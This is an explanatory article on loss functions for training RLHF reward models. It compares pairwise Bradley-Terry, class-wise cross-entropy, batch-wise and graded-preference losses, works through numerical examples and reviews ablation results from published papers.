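# Pairwise and batch-wise losses for training reward models, and what ablation studies show about them

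## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Language model developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements when nobody can define a good answer exactly. Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network so that the chosen response gets the higher number. The loss is the formula that turns scores and judgements into a training signal. The usual loss compares only the two responses that the person judged. Researchers have proposed other losses that compare many more responses or make no comparisons, and have run experiments to find out how much the choice of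 loss matters.

Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as a three-step process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces a human judge in this last step because people could never read all the responses. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers add a separate round of reinforcement learning that rewards verified answers, while RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to put into a rule.

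### Preference pairs and scores

Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Developers usually collect a pair by sampling two responses to a prompt from a model they have already tuned on good examples, then having a human labeller mark the better one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

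Preference pairs vary in how much their two responses differ. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, the prompt is a harmful request, which the preferred response refuses and the rejected response fulfills. In the other, both responses are solutions to a coding problem and read almost the same, but the rejected one has a logical error that makes it useless. The label has the same form in both cases and doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. Some annotators grade the strength of their preference, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which response they preferred.

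To score a response, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer. A language model reads text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and builds a vector of numbers at each position, the hidden state. The hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and the whole response, so the reward model takes that vector, h, and passes it through one linear layer:

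r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and r is the score. The design works for large models with little change. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model of this kind. The developers trained the model for one pass over the preference data, in batches of 256, and found that longer training did not help.

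The network scores each response without access to the other response in the pair. Only the loss compares the two scores.

### From a probability model to a loss

The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of contests between two competitors. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, it served sports analytics and psychometrics long before anyone applied it to language models. The model gives each competitor i a positive strength γᵢ and sets the chance of winning in proportion to strength:

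P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A network's output can be negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as γ = eʳ, where r can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of rᵢ then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

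In a reward model the competitors are two responses to one prompt, and a "win" is a labeller's choice. Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred response and r⁻ for the score of the rejected one. The model then assigns probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻) to the choice that the labeller actually made. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, picks the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities over all pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. What remains for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss:

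L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Some papers, including *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), write the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r⁻ − r⁺)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula, a formula for tournaments, can describe human judgement. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different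 curve, from a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The logistic curve became the standard choice because it fitted somewhat better and made the mathematics easier, so its use is weak evidence about the psychology of annotators.

The assumption of a single scale of value is more restrictive. Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce this pattern. This limits every method that gives each response one number, regardless of the loss used in training.

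There is also very little data per response. When Sun and colleagues wrote, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, had ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. A response in a preference dataset typically takes part in one, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. Training still works because the network computes each score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other responses, including those that no one has judged.

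### How the loss moves the scores

Write d = r⁺ − r⁻ for the score difference. Differentiating the loss with respect to each score gives

∂L/∂r⁺ = −(1 − σ(d)) and ∂L/∂r⁻ = 1 − σ(d)

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts. The size of the push, 1 − σ(d), is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.95 when the preferred response trails by 3, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore dominate training, while pairs it already separates well contribute little.

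That is the gradient with respect to the scores. Training changes the network's parameters θ, and for these the gradient is

∇L = (σ(d) − 1) ∇(r⁺ − r⁻)

The second factor depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. In the final linear layer, the gradient for w is (σ(d) − 1)(h⁺ − h⁻), so two responses with nearly the same hidden state produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. Xie and colleagues measured this on a benchmark with several categories of pairs. The reasoning pairs, where a single mistake can decide which response is right, had the closest hidden states and, on average, the smallest gradients. Of their two example pairs, the coding problem produces the smaller update for the same error in the scores.

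### What the loss leaves open

Take any function f of the prompt alone and add it to every score. The difference within a pair does not change:

(r(x, y⁺) + f(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + f(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding a constant, such as 100 points, to the reward for every response to a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss or its gradient. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, and show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model under the usual reinforcement-learning objective. This makes intuitive sense because a language model chooses among responses to the prompt it receives and cannot change the prompt.

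Preference data compare responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts, so they leave the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined. Similarly, a tournament can rank all its players only if a chain of matches links each player to every other. A trained model still returns definite scores, whose zero points come from the model's starting weights and from whatever its shared parameters pick up while fitting other pairs. Developers often shift the scores afterwards so that they average zero over the dataset, which fixes one overall constant but doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

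A score of 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the pairwise loss, but it does affect any loss that compares responses across prompts.

### Preference accuracy, and an example with two prompts

The usual test of a reward model is its preference accuracy: the share of held-out comparisons, meaning comparisons kept out of training, in which it scores the preferred response higher. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) writes it as

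accuracy = (number of test pairs with r⁺ > r⁻) / (number of test pairs)

*RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark for reward models, consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model must pick the best of four responses. Guessing there gives 25%, so accuracies from the two benchmarks are not on the same scale.

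Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, although their losses are very different. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends also checking calibration (whether the model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%) and how the reward model performs in its eventual use.

A small example makes the difference between losses concrete. Suppose a reward model has scored one preference pair for each of two prompts.

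| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

Both pairs are in the right order, so preference accuracy is 100%. The model gives each labeller's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, so the loss for each pair, and the mean loss, is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Adding 10 to both of prompt B's scores would change neither the accuracy nor the loss. But the rejected response to prompt A, at 1.0, scores higher than the preferred response to prompt B, at 0.5. The pairwise loss doesn't compare those two responses. Other losses evaluate the same four scores differently.

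### Four families of loss

The losses that researchers have tried on preference data differ mainly in which scores they set against each other.

- A pairwise loss uses the score difference within one judged preference pair, and is usually the Bradley-Terry loss.
- A class-wise loss uses only whether a response belongs to the preferred or the rejected class, and ignores which response it was up against.
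- A group loss, also known as a listwise or K-wise loss, covers all the ranked responses to one prompt together.
- A batch-wise loss compares each preferred response with rejected responses throughout the mini-batch, the set of examples that the network processes together in one training step, including responses to other prompts.

With the two prompts above, a batch-wise loss would penalize the reward model for scoring A's rejected response above B's preferred one. No annotator compared those two responses, so this comparison is inferred from the labels they received separately.

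### Ablations, and names that mislead

Researchers run ablations to find out whether the loss matters. An ablation changes one part of a method and holds the rest fixed to measure what that part contributes. For a loss, researchers keep the starting network, the preference pairs and the test the same, and change only the formula.

Xie and colleagues used this approach to test their own variant of the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states lie close together. They trained reward models with several losses on two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, and reported gains of over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI tutors, reports a smaller comparison. Its reward model reached an accuracy of 0.80 with about 4,500 training examples. Requiring the preferred response to win by a set margin, with the same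 number of examples, widened the average gap between preferred and rejected scores from 2.60 to 7.68 but did not improve accuracy, which was 0.79. The best accuracy in that set of experiments, 0.84, came with a larger mix of training data.

Ablations are hard to compare because papers use the same names, such as "pairwise" and "pointwise", for different things. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates video of driving scenes, reports that a pairwise reward model reached 95% test accuracy against 91% for a pointwise one. Its pointwise model scores each image separately and puts the difference through the logistic function, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry set-up, while its pairwise model takes in both images at once. The four-point gap therefore measures a change of architecture and doesn't show whether a pairwise loss beats a class-wise one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots that play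 characters, uses the two words in the same way. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), on models that score single steps of reasoning, instead uses "pointwise" for a class-wise loss, which trains the network to label each step correct or incorrect.

"Batch-wise" has at least three meanings. It can mean putting all the human comparisons of responses to one prompt into the same batch. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and Lambert explains that scattering these closely related pairs through the dataset made the reward model overfit. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, also keeps a prompt's responses together where they fit, partly to avoid processing the same response twice.

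"Batch-wise" can also mean comparison across prompts, as in the batch-wise family above. *Batch-Softmax Contrastive Loss for Pairwise Sentence Scoring Tasks* (2021) applies this idea outside reward modelling. For each question in a batch, its loss treats the answers to all the other questions as wrong, even when a short, common answer would fit several of them. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "batch-wise" describes a penalty that pushes the sum of all rewards in a batch towards zero. This penalty supplements the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss without adding comparisons.

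"Binary" is also ambiguous. The "binary ranking loss" in *MathTutorBench* is a pairwise loss, and Rafailov and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry loss a binary classification problem because a judged pair has two possible outcomes. Elsewhere, "binary" refers to a good/bad or correct/incorrect label on a single response, but such labels can also be used with a pairwise loss. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* turns true/false labels into preference pairs by attaching the right and wrong labels to the same text, then trains the model to score the correctly labeled version higher. Lambert likewise notes that a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem is still a Bradley-Terry model. "Contrastive" is ambiguous too, since Lambert uses it for the plain pairwise loss, while in most of machine learning a contrastive loss compares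 one positive example with a set of negatives. The reliable way to classify a loss is to check which scores appear together in a single term of its formula.

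## The case for comparing only the two responses a person judged

Every term in the plain pairwise loss corresponds to a judgement an annotator made. It requires no assumption about how either response would compare with a third. A loss that compares more responses needs extra comparisons, and some of these may be wrong if no annotator made them.

Prompts also differ in how good their answers tend to be. The worse of two cake recipes may be usable, while the better of two attempts at a hard proof may be wrong. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" do not record this, so a loss that treated them as "good" and "bad" would raise the score of the wrong proof and lower that of the usable recipe. The pairwise loss avoids this problem because anything a prompt adds to both scores cancels in the difference d = r⁺ − r⁻.

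For the same reason, annotators do not need a common scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both people and language models to label preference data. They note that scoring each response separately had worked better elsewhere, but they chose comparisons because it was impractical to make people and models score by the same standard.

The drawback is that the scores have no absolute meaning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that developers therefore cannot set a trustworthy threshold above which a response counts as good enough. This matters for filtering data, but much less for choosing among responses to the same prompt, where only their order matters.

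Some theory supports the idea that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward model puts responses in their true order, the usual reinforcement-learning objective produces a language model with a higher true reward than the one it started from. They also prove that a broad class of pairwise losses recovers the true order. The proof assumes that most people prefer the better response and that every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. Real datasets, in which a response typically appears in one comparison, are far from meeting the second assumption. Still, the result suggests that many losses applied to the same judged pairs should produce similar rankings.

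### The Skywork-Reward ablation

The same team had tested this a year earlier in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained reward models from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, on about 80,000 preference pairs, and compared the plain loss with seven alternatives on RewardBench. For nearly three-quarters of the pairs, another reward model rather than a person had picked the winner.

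| Loss | Formula | Intended effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | Baseline | 93.8 |
| Temperature | −log σ(d/T) | Adjust how sharply probability rises with the lead | 93.7 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(d))^γ · log σ(d) | Concentrate on hard pairs | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2·max(σ(d) − 0.5, 0))^γ · log σ(d) | Also discourage near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | Enforce a lead of at least m | 93.3 |
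| Tempered log | (1 − σ(d)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t < 0 | Change the curvature of the logarithm | 92.9 |
| Margin mean squared error | (d − m)² | Enforce a lead of m | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻)) | Classify each response separately | 87.6 |

The plain loss already gives less weight to pairs the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and the focal loss strengthens this effect. With γ = 2, it multiplies the loss of a pair the model gets right by 3 points by about 0.002, and the loss of a pair it gets wrong by 3 points by about 0.9. The version with a penalty leaves every misranked pair at full weight and reduces the weight only once the preferred response scores higher. The hinge loss stops training on a pair once the preferred response leads by m. The squared version pulls larger leads back down to m, even when the pair is easy.

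The tempered log caps the loss of any one pair at 1/(1 − t). Its gradient shrinks when the model ranks a pair very wrongly, so a mislabeled pair does less damage, but the model also learns less from its own errors. The temperature loss barely changes the problem, because the final layer can cancel T by multiplying its weights by T. The same rankings are possible with the temperature loss and the plain loss, so the 0.1-point difference between them must come from how training proceeds.

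Cross-entropy, a class-wise loss, is the only loss in the table that does not compare the two responses. It had the best safety score, 94.0, but scored 74.9 on chat, compared with 95.8 for the plain loss. This fits the argument about prompts of unequal difficulty, though results from one model are not enough to establish it.

The scores show that none of the alternatives clearly improved on the plain loss, which is a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it was the best overall. The top three scores are within 0.2 points of each other, and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor the values of γ, m, t and T, so a better-tuned focal loss might have come first.

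The training data affected the score at least as much as the choice of loss. RewardBench's maintainers warned the team that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. When the team removed those prompts and retrained with the plain loss, the score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, a change as large as the gap between the plain and hinge losses. The same base model scored only 88.1 after training on a different collection of 700,000 pairs.

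### What leading open reward models use

The team kept the plain loss for its second generation of models and changed the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. One model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, INF-ORM, averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. INF-ORM also used a pairwise loss, but weighted pairs by 10, 3 or 1 depending on the strength of the preference. Because the two projects differ in data and base model, we can't use their scores to rank the two losses. The results do show that models trained with the plain loss could still reach the state of the art in 2025.

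Liu and colleagues also compared existing reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B. Their model trained with the plain loss had the highest average score, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

The evidence from 2026 consists of general descriptions of practice. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) calls the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss part of the standard recipe, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026), a survey, still presents it as the standard framework. These descriptions show that the loss is common, which could reflect convenience as much as quality.

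### Weak updates from similar responses

The main technical weakness of the plain loss is the one that Xie and colleagues measured: similar hidden states lead to small updates, even for misranked pairs. In the final layer, the size of the gradient is

‖∇L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ is the distance between the hidden states of the two responses. Suppose the model misranks two pairs equally badly, with d = −1, so that the first factor is 0.73 for both. If the distances are 0.2 and 2, the gradients are 0.15 and 1.46. Even a pair that the model ranks correctly, with d = 2, produces a gradient of 0.24 at a distance of 2, more than the misranked pair whose responses are close together.

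For the rest of the network, the paper proves only that the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the distance, under a smoothness assumption. This limit keeps gradients small for close pairs but doesn't guarantee large ones for distant pairs. However, among pairs with nearly the same score difference, Xie and colleagues found that gradients grew steadily with distance.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

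L = −v · log σ(d), where v = μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε)

μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats v as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower its loss by moving hidden states apart to shrink the weight. If μ is 1, the two misranked pairs above get weights of about 5 and 0.5, and both produce a final-layer gradient of 0.73. The distances come from work the model does anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

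Xie and colleagues trained small models on a sample of Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data, and on the Skywork data with the overlapping prompts removed. The table lists RewardBench scores for the plain loss and then for NormBT.

| Base model | Training data | Average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Unified-Feedback | 72.3 → 73.6 | 75.4 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Unified-Feedback | 75.2 → 77.0 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
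| Gemma, 2B | Skywork | 78.6 → 80.1 | 77.5 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Skywork | 80.3 → 81.5 | 67.1 → 74.6 |

When the two Gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback disagreed about a test pair, NormBT's advantage was clearest for pairs with similar hidden states, as the analysis predicts. When the comparison was repeated with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, NormBT raised the average score by 1.46 points (±0.61) and the reasoning score by 5.16 (±2.13), while the other categories changed little. This is better evidence than the Skywork ablation offers for any of its differences.

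However, the method is sensitive to its details. Without the running average, the Gemma model's score fell to 67.8, well below the plain loss, and measuring distance by the angle between hidden states gave 71.9, slightly below it. Giving close pairs more weight is also risky. Two responses may be close because one contains a subtle error, or because they are near-duplicates and the label is almost arbitrary, and NormBT increases the weight of both kinds. Xie and colleagues used curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings, and they acknowledge that noisier data may need extra handling.

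It is also unclear how far the gains extend to larger models and other optimisers. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent, whereas the Skywork team used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter. AdamW does not equalise the contributions of pairs within a batch, so the imbalance probably persists, but the experiments do not test this. In any case, NormBT changes how much each judged pair counts without adding comparisons.

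### Using the strength of a preference

When annotators grade how strongly they prefer one response to the other, developers can include those grades in the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing ways to do this.

| Method | Loss | Settings, from strongest preference to weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | −m · log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
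| Soft label | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta tried the margin version for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. With a margin of 3, the preferred response must lead by 3 before the loss falls to what the plain loss gives for a tie. This can penalise a correct ranking heavily. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) calculates that a lead of 1 with a margin of 3 gives a loss of 2.13, against 0.31 for the plain loss and 0.94 for scaling. Margins and scaling both keep pushing the lead upwards without limit. A soft label instead sets a target, because its loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. The target lead is 2.94 for the strongest preference in the table and 0.62 for the weakest.

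Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They instead learn thresholds that divide the possible values of d into grades. For example, a tie might cover −0.5 to 0.5, "slightly better" 0.5 to 2, and "much better" everything above 2. The probability of a grade is σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d), where σ is the logistic function. For d = 1, "slightly better" has probability σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.35, "much better" 0.27, a tie 0.20, and a preference for the other response 0.18. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades likely. On held-out data, the model's predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

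*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss often show a sizeable score difference between responses that annotators considered equal. Adding an explicit probability for ties to the Bradley-Terry model keeps those differences near zero.

Results for graded losses are mixed. On Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues found that margins based on rating differences lowered the RewardBench average by about 1 point for both base models. Scaling raised it by 0.3 points for one model and lowered it by 0.4 for the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that a Bradley-Terry baseline "with margin" slightly improved pair accuracy on role-play dialogue, from 70.4% to 71.0%, or from 73.8% to 75.3% with general data added. Xie and colleagues suggest that noisy grades explain the cases where margins hurt,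 and noise may also explain why the two papers' results differ.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, compute the margin from the model's own probabilities instead of using grades. Their reward model can still generate text, and the margin grows when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. On role-play data, they report an improvement of 13 percentage points over the plain loss, but this includes the effects of an added language-modelling term and extra training data. The margin alone raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 65.0% on consistency with a character's background, and from 55.1% to 61.5% on the character's appeal. The baseline was only slightly better than guessing, so these large gains may not carry over to stronger reward models.

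### Finer labels are not extra comparisons

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment, varying the detail of the labels while holding the loss fixed. For each Skywork pair, they used a strong reward model to estimate the probability z that the first response is better. They then simulated four kinds of annotation. "Oracle" labels are z itself. Binary labels are 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise. The 3-level labels add 0.5 for a tie, and the 5-level labels use 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

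The simulation picks each label at random from the two levels nearest to z, with the probabilities weighted so that the average label equals z. For example, if z is 0.8, the 3-level label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. All four versions use the soft-label loss, which reduces to the plain loss when labels are binary. The table shows mean RewardBench accuracy over five training runs.

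| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3-level | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5-level | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset stayed between 93% and 94% for almost every version. Liu, Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to less noise. All four kinds of label lead to the same loss on average, but a binary label for a nearly even pair is close to random, and a small dataset does not average out all of that randomness.

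The experiment probably overstates how much human grading would help. The finer labels carry more information from a strong reward model, one near the top of RewardBench. The simulated grades are also unbiased by construction, whereas a person who chooses "slightly better" may not mean that 80% of people would agree. A second experiment, which replaced some of the pairs with tied ones, gave less consistent results. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but only from 76.6% to 76.7% for Llama.

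All four versions contain the same pairs, and each loss term still contains two scores for one prompt, so none of this is evidence for comparing more responses. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, even perfect grades for both preferences could not show whether A's rejected response is better than B's preferred one.

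## The case for labelling each response as good or bad, and what it loses

A pairwise loss needs two responses to the same prompt, but much of the feedback that developers could use is about a single response. A chatbot user reads an answer and may press thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the "Love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. These data don't show what the same user would have thought of a different answer.

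A class-wise loss can use this feedback directly, because each training example is just a prompt, a response and a label. It also works on preference pairs if developers label each preferred response good and each rejected one bad.

### Cross-entropy on each response

The usual class-wise loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. It treats σ(r) as the probability that a response is good:

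L = −log σ(r) for a good response

L = −log(1 − σ(r)) for a bad response

The dividing line between good and bad is a score of 0, where the probability is 0.5. The table applies cross-entropy to the earlier example with two prompts. A "push" is the size of the gradient on a score, before averaging.

| Response | Score | Cross-entropy | Push from cross-entropy | Push from pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
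| A, preferred | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 up | 0.27 up |
| A, rejected | 1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 down | 0.27 down |
| B, preferred | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 up | 0.27 up |
| B, rejected | −0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 down | 0.27 down |

The mean cross-entropy is 0.597. More than half of the total comes from A's rejected response, which the model already ranks below the preferred one. Its loss is high only because its score is above 0. The push on it is six times the push on A's preferred response. Together, the two pushes widen the gap between A's scores, but they also lower the average score, which doesn't affect the order. If we add 10 to both of B's scores, the pairwise loss stays at 0.313, but the cross-entropy rises to 2.74.

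In exchange, the scores gain a fixed zero point, which the pairwise loss cannot provide. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this to build a pass/fail check. Professional annotators rated the motion in each generated video as qualified, partially qualified or unqualified. The team dropped the partially qualified videos and trained a reward model with cross-entropy on the rest. The model classified 84.18% of test videos correctly, and the team then used it to report the share of a video generator's output that passed. The 84.18% measures accuracy on single videos rather than on preferences between them, and dropping the borderline videos made the task easier.

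The zero point depends on the mix of labels in the training data. Han and colleagues raised the share of Love reactions from 0.1% to 10%, because a model trained on the original mix would see very few positive examples. This multiplied the odds of a positive label by about 111. An ideal classifier's scores would therefore all rise by log 111, or about 4.7, which moves the zero point but keeps the responses in the same order.

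### How good and bad labels can produce the right order

One objection from the previous section was that "rejected" does not mean "bad", as with a usable cake recipe that lost to a better one. Sun and colleagues offer a reading of the labels that partly answers it. A Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability that one response beats a particular other response. A classifier trained on the same data estimates the probability that a response wins at all, averaged over the opponents it might have met:

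P(y wins) = average over opponents y′ of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r is the true value. If two responses to a prompt are compared against the same range of other responses, the one with the higher true value is more likely to win. A classifier that estimated these probabilities exactly would therefore rank the two responses correctly.

Suppose the opponents for some prompt have true values of 0 or 2, equally often. A response worth 1 wins half the time, so its ideal classification score is 0. A response worth 2 wins 69% of the time, so its ideal score is 0.80. The scores rank the two responses correctly but shrink the true gap between them from 1 to 0.80. If every response to this prompt were worth 10 more, the chances of winning and the scores would stay the same. The usable cake recipe gets a low score because it tends to lose to other recipes, which does no harm when the task is to choose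 among recipes.

However, the classifier has to infer from each prompt's text how strong the competing responses usually are, which a pairwise loss does not require. The argument also fails if responses to the same prompt are compared with different sets of responses. A mediocre response compared only with bad ones may win more often than a good response compared with excellent ones. Datasets that combine responses from several models could easily contain such cases.

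Sun and colleagues also connect classification errors to ordering errors. If a classifier labels the preferred response good and the rejected one bad, it has the pair in the right order. The share of misordered pairs therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. With 5% errors on each class, at least 90% of pairs are in order. With 30% errors on each, the guarantee drops to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The actual share of correctly ordered pairs can be much higher, because a pair can be in order even when one label is wrong. For prompt A, for example, the model classes both responses as good and still ranks them correctly.

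Another theorem in the same paper shows that, when labels are noisy, a model that agrees closely with the annotators' choices will usually agree with the true order too. The theorem's strongest form holds only if annotators are right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs.

### Comparing only the class averages

Another class-wise loss compares the average score of the preferred responses with the average score of the rejected ones:

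L = −log σ(mean of r⁺ − mean of r⁻)

When the data consist of complete pairs, the gap between the two means equals the mean of the pair differences d. Anything a prompt adds to both of its scores cancels, as it does in the pairwise loss. In the two-prompt example, the means are 1.25 and 0.25, and the loss is 0.313, the same as the pairwise loss.

The two losses agree there only because both pairs have the same difference. The function −log σ is convex, so its value at the average difference is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). A large difference in one pair can therefore hide a wrong order in another. Suppose two pairs have scores (5, 0) and (0, 1), with the preferred response first. The model ranks the second pair wrongly, but the class means are 2.5 and 0.5, which still favours the preferred responses by 2.

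| | Class-mean loss | Mean pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.660 |
| Push on the preferred response at 5 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Push on the preferred response at 0 | 0.060 | 0.366 |

The class-mean loss pushes both preferred responses equally hard, although the first pair is already in the right order. The pairwise loss pushes the preferred response in the second, misordered pair about six times harder than the class-mean loss does, and barely pushes the other. Training could also reduce the class-mean loss to below 0.0001 without fixing the second pair, by raising the score of 5 to 21, and preference accuracy would still be 50%.

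The problem comes from averaging the scores before computing the loss, not from the class labels. Cross-entropy uses the same labels but computes a loss for each response before averaging. Averaged over these four responses, it pushes the misordered preferred response's score up by 0.125 and its partner's down by 0.183, and barely changes the score at 5. With unpaired data, the class-mean loss is also weaker because the prompt offsets no longer cancel. If most of the good responses came from easy prompts, the gap between the means would partly measure how easy the prompts were.

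### Classification against Bradley-Terry with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues did the most extensive tests supporting classification, with more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without additional fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

The team used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair, the simulated annotator chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the true scores and β sets how reliable the annotator is. Most mistakes therefore fell on pairs with similar scores, as one would expect from people.

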